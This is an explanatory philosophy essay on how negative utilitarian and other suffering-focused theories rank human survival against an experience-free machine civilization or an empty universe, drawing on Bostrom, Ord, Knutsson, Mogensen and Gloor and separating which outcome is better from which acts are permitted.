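# Why suffering-focused ethics can rank a civilization without consciousness above human survival

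## Which outcomes are being compared, and what is a civilization without experience?

Suffering-focused ethics is a group of moral views that give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Some count only suffering, while others also count happiness but give it less weight or hold that the worst agonies outweigh any amount of it. The best-known of these views is negative utilitarianism. Antinatalism, the view that bringing new people into existence is wrong or always harms them, often reaches similar conclusions for different reasons. All of these views have the awkward implication that a future with nobody in it to suffer can be better than a future full of people, even when most of those people are glad to be alive.

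Human survival is usually compared with an empty planet. Advanced AI raises another possibility, in which humans are gone and have been replaced by a society of machines that act, plan and build but feel nothing. These machines do not suffer, so any reasoning that favours the empty planet over human survival seems to favour the machine planet too. This is only a claim about which future would be better. The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, surveys thinkers who believe that human extinction would be an improvement and finds that almost none of them advocate murder as the means. Many expressly forbid any method that would cause suffering or cut lives short.

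### Experience, and why a clever thing might lack it

In 1974 Thomas Nagel proposed that a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, and this has become the standard criterion for consciousness. There is something it is like for a bat to find its way by echo, although humans cannot imagine what. Presumably there is nothing it is like to be a brick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) distinguishes about a dozen senses of "conscious", and the ethical argument depends on Nagel's.

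Experience is easy to confuse with what the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness. Information is conscious in Block's sense when a system can use it to reason and guide action, whether or not the system feels anything. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen (2025) remarks that something like this trivially exists in most recent AI systems, since the output of one computation serves as the input to another. This does not show whether those systems have experiences.

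*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reserves "sentience" for experience that feels good or bad to the one who has it (experience with a valence). Other writers use the word more loosely, for any creature that senses its surroundings and responds to them. In the comparison of futures, a sentient being is one with experience in Nagel's sense, including the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. The comparison depends almost entirely on that capacity, because suffering requires being able to feel bad.

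One reason to think intelligence could exist without feeling is that intelligence can be defined without mentioning feeling. VanRullen adopts Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a small program that solves calculus problems, probably better than most people can, and few would call it conscious. VanRullen therefore represents intelligence and consciousness as two separate axes. A system high on the first and at zero on the second is what philosophers call a zombie, something that behaves as a conscious mind would but has no inner life.

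Scientists explain a mind by describing what it does, how it changes and how its parts fit together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* points out that even after a complete explanation of this kind, one can still meaningfully ask why any of it is conscious. If so, the idea of something that does everything a mind does without feeling anything at least makes sense.

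The idea of a civilization without consciousness can be coherent even if such a civilization is impossible. Intelligence and consciousness go together in humans, and perhaps they have to. VanRullen takes seriously the hypothesis that some advanced abilities, such as general reasoning or monitoring one's own thoughts, depend on consciousness. If that is right, no civilization without consciousness could run itself. The moral question would remain as a hypothetical, because one can ask what a theory implies about a case without believing the case will occur, as moral philosophers often do. The ranking of futures therefore does not depend on settling which machines, if any, could be conscious.

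### Bostrom's uninhabited society

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early description of such a civilization in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), under the heading "The Mindless Outsourcers". He starts with people who copy their minds onto computers. Researchers then learn to isolate single faculties, such as arithmetic or language, and connect them to faculties from other minds. Standard modules work together more easily, so they earn more. Competition leads the uploaded people to outsource what they used to do themselves, starting with their accounts, then the wording of their thoughts, and finally the decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to keep their minds whole, like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, are less efficient and lose out over time.

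A civilization without experience may be richer and cleverer than anything that exists today, yet contain no being whose welfare matters. Bostrom calls it "an uninhabited society". He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, since he sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind on neurons and a mind on silicon, but he sees a loss if none of those machines can enjoy the wealth. He compares them to corporations, which are complex but which most people assume have no consciousness beyond that of their members. We close down a corporation without moral qualms when it serves nobody's welfare.

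A decade later, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Evolution happens to motivate animals through pleasure and pain, but an artificial worker might run better on an explicit table of goals. Competition would then favour workers without feelings, and perhaps without consciousness. Bostrom says that this could eliminate "almost all value from the future", and compares the result to a Disneyland with no children.

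Just before this passage, however, Bostrom considers workers who do feel. He asks the reader to imagine running on a steep treadmill, lungs gasping, with the next break more than 49 years away and death due at the same moment. He says nobody knows that this will not happen, though he does not predict it. He thinks it could be desirable to have an escape hatch into "death and oblivion" in case the quality of life permanently fell below the level at which annihilation is preferable. So he too ranks no experience above sufficiently bad experience. He considers the uninhabited society a catastrophe because of the good lives that might have existed instead. A reader who expects those lives to be worse, or who gives the bad in them more weight, has no reason to agree that it is a catastrophe.

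### The four outcomes

Four futures are enough to bring out the disagreement.

| Outcome | Humans | Other sentient animals | A machine society | Can anyone suffer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human survival | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Extinction with wildlife | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Non-conscious civilization | No | No | Yes | No |
| Empty universe | No | No | No | No |

By stipulation, the non-conscious civilization contains no sentient life, which rules out people, animals, and machines that feel even slightly. Without this strict condition, a non-sentient machine society that left the oceans full of fish would qualify, though it would be morally equivalent to human extinction with surviving wildlife. The condition also excludes a future allowed for in Bostrom's 2004 paper, in which conscious beings survive indefinitely as a shrinking share of the population. For simplicity, no sentient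 life exists beyond Earth in any of the four cases.

"Human" here means *Homo sapiens*, though some of the literature uses the word more broadly. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. By that definition, a superintelligent machine that killed and replaced everyone would count as humanity, so human extinction would not have occurred. Two people using this definition can agree that extinction must be avoided even while one of them is working to build a machine to replace *Homo sapiens*.

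The four outcomes are also states, considered apart from how they came about. Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process of dying out, from being extinct, the state that follows, much as writers on death distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or premature death, but people disagree about whether being extinct would be bad. To focus on that disagreement, the comparison leaves out how humans disappeared. This is a large omission, and any judgement about an actual event would have to take the process into account.

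### Better is one question, permitted is another

An axiology is a theory that orders outcomes from better to worse. Hilary Greaves uses this definition in *Population axiology* and argues that every plausible moral theory includes an axiology, even if it also includes side-constraints or prerogatives. Side-constraints rule out certain acts even when those acts would make things better, and prerogatives let people give extra weight to their own lives and projects.

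In the textbook case, a surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor for the organs. Most people would agree that five survivors are better than one, but would still deny that the surgeon may kill. These judgments are consistent because one is about outcomes and the other is about acts. Similarly, the claim that a world without experience would be better than human survival does not by itself imply that anyone should do anything. Some theories tie the two questions closely together. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", because of everything that would be lost.

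An outcome can also be better than every alternative without being good. Torres cites the philosopher Simon Knutsson, who considers an empty world the best possible one but would not call it good.

### The traditional ranking, and how it can flip

The baseline is traditional utilitarianism, on which the right act yields the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering. Utilitarians usually rank outcomes by the total view. *Population Ethics*, part of an online guide to utilitarianism, defines this as the view that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. The total is the number of individuals multiplied by their average quality of life. A hundred people at level 10 and two hundred people at level 5 both come to 1,000, so those worlds are equally good. The scale needs a zero, and as Greaves explains, theorists generally place it where a life becomes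 worth living.

An empty universe has no individuals, so its total from now on is zero. (The past is the same in all four outcomes, so it doesn't affect the comparison.) A non-conscious civilization may hold trillions of machines, but none of them has well-being, so its total is also zero and the two outcomes tie. Human survival ranks above both if life is good on balance, possibly by an enormous margin. Torres recounts the astronomer Carl Sagan's calculation that some 500 trillion people would be born if humanity lasted another ten million years at a constant population, with lives of a hundred years. If their lives were worth living on average, then on the total view all that well-being would be lost in either experience-free outcome. The rank of extinction with wildlife depends on whether the lives of wild animals are good on balance, which is much harder to judge.

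The tie at zero depends on the assumption that only experience counts. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness. Someone who accepts such an account might prefer the machines to nothing.

A utilitarian ranks survival above the two experience-free outcomes only if life is good on balance. Bostrom cites worldwide surveys in which people rate their happiness at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. This is some support, although it relies on self-reports and covers one species. A utilitarian who concluded from the evidence that the total was negative would have to rank both experience-free outcomes above survival, without changing anything in the theory. Raising the level of well-being at which an extra life improves the world can produce the same ranking. Greaves describes critical level theories, which set this threshold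 above zero. If the threshold is 3 and the average human life is at 2, each additional average life makes the world worse by one unit, even though it is worth living.

Suffering-focused views can start from the same facts about how people's lives go and change only how much suffering counts, so they need neither the darker evidence nor the higher threshold. Suppose a human future contains 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering. If both count equally, the total is plus 40, and survival ranks above both the non-conscious civilization and the empty universe, which each total zero because they contain no happiness or suffering. If only suffering counts, the human future totals minus 60 and ranks below both, which remain at zero. A larger human future then makes survival worse, whereas on the traditional view it made extinction a greater loss.

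## How do negative utilitarian theories rank the four outcomes?

The modern idea of leaving happiness out of the sum goes back to two notes in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), by the philosopher of science Karl Popper. He proposed replacing the utilitarian aim of the greatest happiness with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". He thought that people in pain appeal directly for help, while people who are doing well anyway make no similar appeal for more happiness. He added that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, especially another person's pain.

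Read literally, the formula makes a world without people as good as any world could be, since nobody in it suffers. Popper probably did not mean this. He offered it as a principle of public policy, "admittedly not the only one", alongside tolerance of the tolerant and resistance to tyranny. He also wanted unavoidable suffering, such as hunger during a food shortage, to be shared as equally as possible, which would not matter to someone who cared only about total suffering. He was arguing largely against utopian planners. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought they excused present misery by pointing to future happiness, and that poverty and disease were clearer targets for a government than happiness.

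The name "negative utilitarianism" comes from a critic, the philosopher R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), though the encyclopedia credits Popper with the name too. Smart attacks the theory with the case of a ruler who could painlessly destroy humanity, but he concedes that the case "does not quite work as it stands" against Popper, who also had other principles. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), reports that Popper replied that the conclusion would follow if minimising suffering were the criterion of right action, but that he had never intended it as one. Smart's brother, the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, thought charity required the same reading in another paper called *Negative utilitarianism* (1989), where he wrote that Popper would have been "a singularly muddle headed" negative utilitarian if he had been one at all.

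Ord goes further and treats the formula as a rule of thumb for policy makers. The Center for Reducing Suffering, in its *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, objects that Popper called the fight against suffering a duty and did not limit that duty to governments. The wording of the notes seems to support the Center. But the Center agrees with Ord that Popper was not a utilitarian. Popper believed that suffering and happiness are morally unequal, and others turned that belief into a way of ranking whole worlds.

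### The formulas

Let H be all the future happiness in an outcome, and S all the future suffering. Traditional utilitarians value the outcome at H − S. Negative utilitarians have changed this formula in four ways.

Strict negative utilitarians value an outcome at −S, so happiness matters only where it prevents or relieves suffering. Knutsson (2016), in a reply to Ord's essay, says that philosophers who write "negative utilitarianism" without an adjective usually mean this version. Ord calls it "absolute", Knutsson calls it "strong", and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, calls it "classical".

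On weighted negative utilitarianism, an outcome's value is H − kS, where k > 1 is the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Setting k to 1 gives the traditional view. Ord also allows k to vary with the amount of suffering, but a constant k is enough to show how the view works.

The lexical view has no exchange rate, and it does not give outcomes a score. It orders them as a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Outcome A is better than outcome B if A contains less suffering. If they contain exactly the same amount, the one with more happiness is better. So happiness counts for something, but no quantity of it can make up for one extra pinprick. (For any fixed list of outcomes, a weighted view with a large enough k produces the same order.)

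Lexical threshold negative utilitarians let happiness make up for ordinary suffering but not for suffering beyond a certain depth. Mogensen defines the view in terms of whole lives. Pick a level of lifetime welfare so wretched that he labels it "tortured". Take any population X, then add as many wonderful lives as you like, together with a single tortured one. The enlarged population is worse than X alone. In symbols:

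X ≻ X + Y + [L_tortured]

Here Y is the group of wonderful lives, the bracket holds one life at the tortured level, and ≻ means "morally better than". X can be everyone who has lived so far, so the definition applies directly to the choice of futures. It implies that if the coming centuries hold billions of happy people and one tortured person, it would have been better for none of them to exist.

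Mogensen's definition doesn't specify how to compare outcomes that contain no tortured lives. The calculations below use the simplest way to complete it, which is to prefer the outcome with fewer tortured lives and to compare H − S if the numbers are equal.

Ord wrote that he knew of no mainstream philosopher who had ever supported negative utilitarianism, but Knutsson found some. J. W. N. Watkins described himself as a "sort of negative utilitarian", and Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, in *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations* (1995), said they held some form of negative utilitarianism and tried to work out which to accept. The Center for Reducing Suffering names defenders of each form: Clark Wolf for the lexical view, at least for questions about population, the Victorian psychologist Edmund Gurney for something like the threshold view, and Jamie Mayerfeld for the weighted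 view. For the strict view it names Arthur Schopenhauer, though only for his theory of value, and Ord doubts that Schopenhauer was a consequentialist. Mogensen sets out an argument for the threshold view without endorsing it.

### One example, four theories

Suppose human survival contains 140 units of happiness and 90 of suffering. People account for 100 of the happiness and 30 of the suffering, and other animals for the remaining 40 and 60. If humans die out and wildlife survives, animals spread into the fields and cities, and their totals grow to 60 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. The non-conscious civilization and the empty universe contain neither. Nobody has measured the real amounts, and these numbers are invented only to show where the theories disagree.

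| Theory | Human survival | Extinction with wildlife | Non-conscious civilization, empty universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional (H − S) | +50 | −40 | 0 |
| Weighted, k = 1.5 | +5 | −90 | 0 |
| Weighted, k = 2 | −40 | −140 | 0 |
| Strict (−S) | −90 | −100 | 0 |
| Lexical | Second | Last | Tied for first |
| Threshold, no tortured lives | +50 | −40 | 0 |
| Threshold, tortured lives in both populated outcomes | Below the experience-free outcomes | Below the experience-free outcomes | Tied for first |

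Traditional utilitarians rank survival first, the two experience-free outcomes next, and wildlife alone last. Strict negative utilitarians rank the experience-free outcomes first, then survival, then wildlife alone. Lexical negative utilitarians, who use happiness only to break ties in suffering, give the same ranking as strict ones, because the only outcomes with equal suffering are the two that contain none, and those also contain equal happiness.

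The weighted view can rank survival above or below the non-conscious civilization, depending on k, the weight it gives to suffering. Survival is worth 140 − 90k, which reaches zero when k is 14/9, or about 1.56. Anyone who gives suffering more weight than that must rank survival below the non-conscious civilization. This weight is not extreme, since someone who thinks suffering matters twice as much as happiness is well past it.

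The break-even weight is the ratio of happiness to suffering, H/S, so it does not depend on the size of the future. If a civilization spreads to a thousand planets and keeps the same mixture of happiness and suffering, both totals grow a thousandfold and the break-even weight stays the same. On a weighted view, such growth multiplies the future's net value but does not change whether that value is positive or negative.

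The result depends heavily on whose experience the totals include. In the example, people alone have 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, so their break-even weight is about 3.3. At k = 2, human lives are therefore still good on balance (100 − 60 = 40), but adding the animals (40 − 120 = −80) makes the total for survival negative. The Center for Reducing Suffering makes a related criticism of Ord's description of one kind of pessimistic utilitarian as believing that suffering outweighs happiness in most human lives. Because non-human animals are the great majority of existing beings, an impartial utilitarian could consider human life good on balance and still consider the overall total bad.

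Wildlife alone ranks below survival on every view whose ranking the numbers determine. For strict and lexical negative utilitarians, this depends on the assumption that the extra suffering of animals (40 units) exceeds the suffering that ends with humanity (30). If wildlife alone contained 80 units of suffering instead of 100, both would rank survival last, and so would weighted negative utilitarians with a k above 8. All of them would still rank the experience-free outcomes highest.

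A break-even weight of 1.56 is meaningful only if happiness and suffering are measured on the same scale. Doubling every figure in the suffering column and lowering k from 2 to 1 would leave the ranking unchanged. Ord uses this problem to argue against weighted views. If the scale measures moral importance, a unit of suffering matters as much as a unit of happiness by definition, so k has to be 1. He concludes that the scale must measure how much an experience contributes to a person's own well-being. Weighted negative utilitarians will then regard some trades that benefit everybody as changes for the worse. For example, if each person gladly accepts 5 units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness, everyone is better off, but with k at 3 the theory counts a net loss of 5 units per person.

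Knutsson answers that traditional utilitarians have this problem too, if it is one, because they also need to know how much happiness exactly cancels a given agony. He seems right, although his answer doesn't address the trade that benefits everybody. Strict and lexical views avoid the scaling problem because they only compare suffering with suffering. Popper might have liked this, since he complained that utilitarians treat degrees of pain as negative degrees of pleasure.

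### A near-perfect future

An optimist could fairly object that 140 units of happiness and 90 of suffering is too pessimistic an estimate of humanity's future. Suppose instead that survival contains 1,000,000 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering, counting animals as well as humans.

Traditional utilitarians value the near-perfect future at 999,999. A weighted view with k = 10 values it at 999,990, and k would have to exceed a million for the non-conscious civilization to rank higher. The strict view ranks the non-conscious civilization higher because it is worth 0 and the near-perfect future is worth −1. The lexical view gives the same ranking because it compares suffering first. The near-perfect future contains 1 unit of suffering and the non-conscious civilization contains 0, so happiness doesn't affect the result.

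Ord illustrates this with a utopia of love and joy in which somebody carelessly pricks a thumb on a rose thorn, though the pleasure of smelling the rose already makes up for the pain. On the lexical view, it would still be right to prevent the prick by reducing everyone to a life whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes (an image from the philosopher Derek Parfit). The lexical view also ranks the non-conscious civilization, which lacks even those pleasures, above the utopia with the thorn.

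Strict and lexical views do differ when there is no suffering. A lexical negative utilitarian prefers both a painless paradise and a painless world of muzak and potatoes to the non-conscious civilization, because all three tie on suffering and the first two contain more happiness. A strict negative utilitarian is indifferent among all three. Ord expects nearly everyone who hears this to give up the strict view for the lexical one. But the lexical view ranks human survival above the non-conscious civilization only if humanity's future contains no suffering at all.

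The ranking also depends on what counts toward S. So far S has included every painful experience, even a brief one in a very good life. A strict negative utilitarian could instead count only lives that are bad on the whole, somewhat as Mogensen's threshold applies to lifetimes. If the single unit of suffering in the near-perfect future were spread across happy lives, that future would then score 0 and only tie with the machines.

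On a threshold view, the ranking depends on whether anyone's suffering is severe enough to cross the threshold, not just on the total. In the earlier example, all human and animal suffering came to 90 units, so the one unit in the near-perfect future could be a great deal of misery. If it is spread over trillions of people as mild headaches, it crosses no threshold, and the near-perfect future ranks far above the non-conscious civilization. If it falls on one person who is tortured for their whole life, the ranking reverses.

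### Where the threshold lies

Threshold negative utilitarians disagree about whether the threshold applies to whole lives or to moments. Mogensen applies it to whole lives, so a month of agony followed by fifty years of contentment may not cross it, because the life may still be well worth living. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, applies it to moments. In his view, suffering crosses the threshold if the person enduring it would not, at that moment, agree to continue in return for anything later. The month of agony may meet that standard. Two people who agree on every fact about the human future could therefore disagree about whether it is better or worse than a non-conscious civilization.

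Ord doubts that there can be a threshold. He considers a long series of pains, from agony down to a pinprick, with each barely distinguishable from the next. If each is only finitely many times worse than the one below it, agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. By similar steps, a million people in agony are only finitely many times worse than one person with a pinprick. Some amount of happiness, perhaps a good year of life, makes up for the pinprick. Adding more happiness in small steps eventually makes up for the million in agony. To resist this, Ord argues, a believer in the threshold has to accept a sudden jump somewhere, whether between two nearly identical pains, at the addition of one more pinprick, or in the value that extra happiness can add.

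If Ord's argument works, the threshold view becomes something like the weighted view, with a very large weight on the worst pains, and enough happiness could always make human survival the better outcome. One of Knutsson's three replies is that the threshold view does not require any suffering to be "infinitely worse" than another, only worse than any number of certain lesser things. Another is that the line between bearable and unbearable suffering may be blurred, just as some people are bald and others are not, though no single hair makes the difference. A blurred line makes the jump easier to accept, but if the worst lives in some human future fall in the blurred region, there may be no definite answer to whether that future is better than the non-conscious civilization.

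Knutsson's last reply is that the value of happiness may level off. Suppose it can never exceed 1 million units. Happiness can then make up for suffering worth 500,000 units but never for suffering worth 2 million, and no two similar pains need differ enormously in badness. On this version, unlike the plain weighted view, the size of the future matters. If the future in the example of 140 and 90 becomes a little over 11,000 times larger, its suffering passes 1 million while the value of its happiness stays at the ceiling. Beyond that size, survival ranks below the non-conscious civilization, and further growth makes it worse. Even the near-perfect future ranks below the non-conscious civilization once it is more than a million times larger.

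### When the machines come out ahead

| Theory | Condition for ranking the non-conscious civilization above human survival |
|---|---|
| Strict | The human future contains any suffering |
| Lexical | The human future contains any suffering |
| Weighted | Happiness is less than k times suffering |
| Lexical threshold | Some life falls below the threshold or, if none does, suffering exceeds happiness |
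| Traditional | Suffering exceeds happiness |

Nobody seriously expects a human future free of all suffering, so strict and lexical negative utilitarians will in practice always prefer the non-conscious civilization. Better medicine, kinder institutions and happier animals would reduce the difference in suffering between the two outcomes but not eliminate it.

Weighted negative utilitarians have to estimate the ratio of happiness to suffering across all sentient beings and compare it with their k. The happiness surveys that Bostrom cites do not provide that ratio, because they leave out animals and do not measure happiness and suffering on a common scale. Ord thinks the average human life contains a fair amount of positive well-being. A weighted negative utilitarian could agree with him and still prefer the machines if k is high enough or animals fare badly enough.

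On a threshold view, the average level of suffering hardly matters, and the relevant evidence is about the worst lives. Halving everyone's everyday pain could reverse a weighted ranking, but it would not change a threshold ranking if even one torture chamber kept running. Ord interprets David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, as holding a threshold view. Pearce writes that no amount of happiness could justify Auschwitz, or outweigh the pain and despair that occur somewhere every second. If the threshold is near that level of suffering, human history has crossed it many times, and a long human future would very probably cross it again.

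Mogensen points out that one can set the threshold much lower, at a life so abysmal that nobody can be sure anyone will ever live it. The threshold view might then not favour extinction, although he grants that such versions may be "mere theoretical curiosities". The ranking would also depend on how the view handles risk. If even a tiny chance of one such life outweighs any amount of happiness, the view would still favour extinction, because nobody could rule out that chance over a long enough future.

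## Why would anyone give suffering this much weight?

Many people share Popper's feeling that someone in pain has a stronger claim on our help than someone who could merely be happier, but they can differ on how much more weight to give suffering. One person might count suffering double, while another thinks that no amount of happiness makes up for torture. These two people may disagree about whether human survival is better than a civilization without consciousness.

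In a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Mogensen derives the lexical threshold view, on which no amount of happiness makes up for a sufficiently terrible life, from a handful of principles that many people already accept. None of these principles has anything to do with extinction. He does not conclude that the view is true. Most of the paper is about what a person who rejects it has to give up.

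### From ten billion tortured lives to one

Mogensen calls a life "lousy" if it is almost but not quite worth living. According to the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, some number of lousy lives would be worse than ten billion long lives of pure agony. This mirrors Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion excellent ones. The philosopher Tim Mulgan finds the reverse version at least as repugnant. Mogensen's torture premise is the opposite claim, that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy lives.

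His other main premise, the outweighing premise, is that adding some excellent lives to the world together with lives not worth living makes the world worse overall if there are enough of the bad lives. This holds however good the excellent lives are, and even if each bad life is only slightly bad.

The proof also needs three assumptions about "better than". Any two populations can be compared (completeness). If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C (transitivity). And adding the same people to both populations never changes how they compare (separability).

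Write T for a tortured life, L for a lousy one, and ≽ for "at least as good as". Suppose that one tortured life is at least as good as 1,000 lousy ones:

T ≽ 1,000 L

Adding one tortured life to both sides gives 2T ≽ 1,000 L + T. Adding 1,000 lousy lives to both sides of the original line gives 1,000 L + T ≽ 2,000 L. By transitivity, 2T ≽ 2,000 L. Repeating the procedure leads eventually to

10 billion T ≽ 10 trillion L

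But the torture premise rules this out when its number is ten billion. The same argument works for any other number in place of 1,000, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of lousy lives.

The outweighing premise implies that, for any number of wonderful lives, adding them along with enough lousy lives is worse than adding nobody. A single tortured life is worse than that many lousy lives, so replacing the lousy lives with one tortured life makes the addition even worse. Therefore, no amount of happiness in other people's lives can make up for one tortured life.

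### What it costs to reject the argument

The proof is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of its assumptions. Mogensen says he cannot take rejecting transitivity seriously. Without separability, the value of having a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, and Parfit objected that Egyptology cannot be relevant to deciding whether to have children.

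Completeness is easier to give up. Mogensen finds it plausible that some populations are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. But the proof uses completeness only to get from ten billion tortured lives down to one. Without it, the proof still shows that no amount of happiness makes up for ten billion tortured lives. That higher threshold offers limited reassurance. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people, and with that many, the expected number of tortured lives stays below ten billion only if each person's risk of such a life is below one in a billion billion.

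Someone who rejects the torture premise can accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion instead. Traditional utilitarians who add up welfare are committed to it anyway, and some philosophers do not find it repugnant. The torture premise is probably the easiest part of the argument to resist. It implies that no quantity of a small harm can match a great one, and Mogensen acknowledges that he starts from such a lexical claim. Ord's series of barely distinguishable pains, which he uses against thresholds, is also an objection to this premise. If a slightly larger number of slightly less terrible lives can always be as bad, then after enough small steps, some number of lousy lives is as bad as lives of torture.

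One could also say that a huge number of lousy lives is neither better nor worse than the tortured lives. Mogensen shows that this does not help much. If we keep the outweighing premise, it follows that the instant disappearance of all sentient life would not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives, however many blissful lives that future also contained.

The remaining option is to reject the outweighing premise and say that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh them. Mogensen describes a theory of this kind, lexical total utilitarianism, which gives each life a pair of numbers. The first measures how the life goes in deep matters such as autonomy and meaning, and the second trivial pleasures and discomforts. In the simplest version, we add up each number across all lives and compare outcomes by the first total, using the second only to break ties.

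Suppose an excellent life scores (1, 0) and a lousy life scores (0, −1). If a tortured life scores (−5, 0), six excellent lives outweigh it, so the threshold is gone. But one excellent life and a trillion lousy ones come to (1, −1 trillion), which beats (0, 0), the score for adding nobody, because the first number takes priority. Anyone who accepts this scoring must therefore say that a single excellent life justifies a trillion lives that are not worth living.

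That may be easier for an optimist to accept after considering animals. There are perhaps 10,000 trillion ants, and a cod can leave a million or more young, almost none of which survive to reproduce. Mogensen considers it "disturbingly plausible" that most sentient animals have lives not worth living. But many of these lives are so short, and perhaps so dimly conscious, that they may be only slightly bad. He thinks this could also be true of the nearly nine billion chickens that American farms raised for meat in 2007. If enough slightly bad lives always outweigh good ones, animals could easily make human survival worse than a world without experience. Otherwise, the best human lives may be enough to make survival the better outcome.

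Someone might find the conclusion intuitively true without relying on the proof. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld thinks a thought experiment by William James supports it, and Mogensen considers a later version by Ursula Le Guin. In her story, the happiness of the city of Omelas depends on the misery of one child in a locked room. Most citizens come to accept this, but a few walk away and never return. Many readers sympathise with those who leave, although leaving doesn't help the child. Mogensen therefore suspects that readers are objecting to the wrong of using an innocent child for other people's benefit, and to complicity in it. He then imagines that the child lives in a far-off country and that her suffering doesn't benefit the city, although rescuing her would destroy its happiness. He no longer has the same reaction, but Mayerfeld reports that he keeps his own intuition after a change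 of this kind.

Mogensen thinks the greatest drawback of the threshold view is that it seems to favour extinction. Knutsson (2024) would not count this as a drawback. In an essay on population ethics, he writes that the best possible population size is zero, and that implying this does not make a theory flawed.

### Is happiness only the absence of trouble?

Knutsson denies that positive welfare exists. On his view, a life can go more or less badly, and the best possible life is one that does not go badly at all. This implies that one small frustration would make an otherwise perfect life worse than no life, which may seem strange. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Christoph Fehige, who held a similar view about preferences and compared a person whose every preference is satisfied to a barrel full to the rim. Taking out a glass of water makes the barrel slightly less full, but nothing could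 have made it fuller. Because a perfect life is only neutral on Knutsson's view, one frustration makes it slightly worse than neutral and does not turn something good into something bad.

If Knutsson is right, happiness is always zero in the utilitarian formula H − S. Even a traditional utilitarian would then value every future at −S, as strict negative utilitarians do, and would rank the non-conscious civilization above any human future with suffering in it, without giving suffering extra weight.

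Knutsson (2022) defends part of this picture in a draft paper. He calls an experience undisturbed if it is completely free of a very long list of unpleasant feelings, including aches, boredom, regret, effort, loneliness and any sense that something ought to be better. He claims that no experience feels better than an undisturbed one. The Epicureans of ancient Greece similarly thought that pleasure reaches its limit once all pain is gone. Knutsson's claim is only about how experiences feel, so it does not settle what makes a life good. Someone who thinks that knowledge or achievement is good in itself could accept it and still believe in positive welfare.

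Lukas Gloor's *Tranquilism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017) proposes a related theory of value, in which a moment of experience is as good as it can be for a person if and only if she has no craving for change. A craving is a felt need for the present experience to be different, such as a smoker's need for a cigarette or the wish to get out of an uncomfortable shoe. Goals differ from cravings because a person can want a university degree without being bothered at that moment by not having one. Gloor finds some support for his theory in pain asymbolia, a condition in which patients say they feel pain but do not mind it. If their pain is not bad for them, then pain may normally be bad because of the craving for it to stop.

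Gloor also asks the reader to imagine lying in bed at three in the morning, half asleep and perfectly comfortable. The most intense pleasure of your life is available nearby, but you would have to walk through the cold for a minute to reach it, and after two hours you would go back to sleep and forget it. He thinks it is fine to stay in bed. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is good in itself, would have to say that you are missing out on something valuable, but according to tranquilism you lack nothing.

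Dreamless sleep, death and non-existence contain no cravings either, and Gloor concludes that they are among the best states. He acknowledges that this is an extra step, because the definition covers only experiences. He does not present tranquilism as a complete moral theory. He grants that it makes an empty world better in one respect than a world with many happy beings and a few suffering ones, but he thinks other considerations, such as people's goals, could override this. A tranquilist could therefore still prefer human survival for the sake of people who want to go on living, though it would be harder to do so for the sake of people who do not exist yet and have no goals.

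An obvious objection is that some experiences feel better than neutral. Tim O'Keefe, who writes about Epicurus, imagines being warm, full and hydrated when somebody offers him a chocolate. He greatly enjoys it, and he seems to feel more pleasure than he did before.

Knutsson replies that being warm, full and hydrated is far from being undisturbed. The person with the chocolate might also have been bored, tense or a little worried, and the chocolate may have relieved those feelings. Knutsson says that whenever he pays attention to his own experience he finds some disturbance, if only the pressure of the floor on the soles of his feet. Some other people with a background in philosophy said they could always find one too, but another said he sometimes found none, for instance during meditation. Knutsson suggests that people might overlook a disturbance because they have grown used to it, are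 poor at introspection or expect to be feeling fine. He also quotes the philosopher Daniel Haybron, who suggests that anxiety can keep people alert to danger without their realising they are anxious.

This reply makes the chocolate a weaker counterexample, but it also makes Knutsson's claim very hard to test. If people are rarely or never undisturbed, nobody can compare an undisturbed moment with a delicious one. Knutsson also cites the principle that reports of having an experience deserve more weight than reports of not having one. He uses it to support people who notice disturbances, but the person eating the chocolate is also reporting an experience, a positive one. He says he aims only to show that the claim remains "a reasonable contender", and he probably succeeds, but that is far from enough to justify ranking a world without experience above a happy one.

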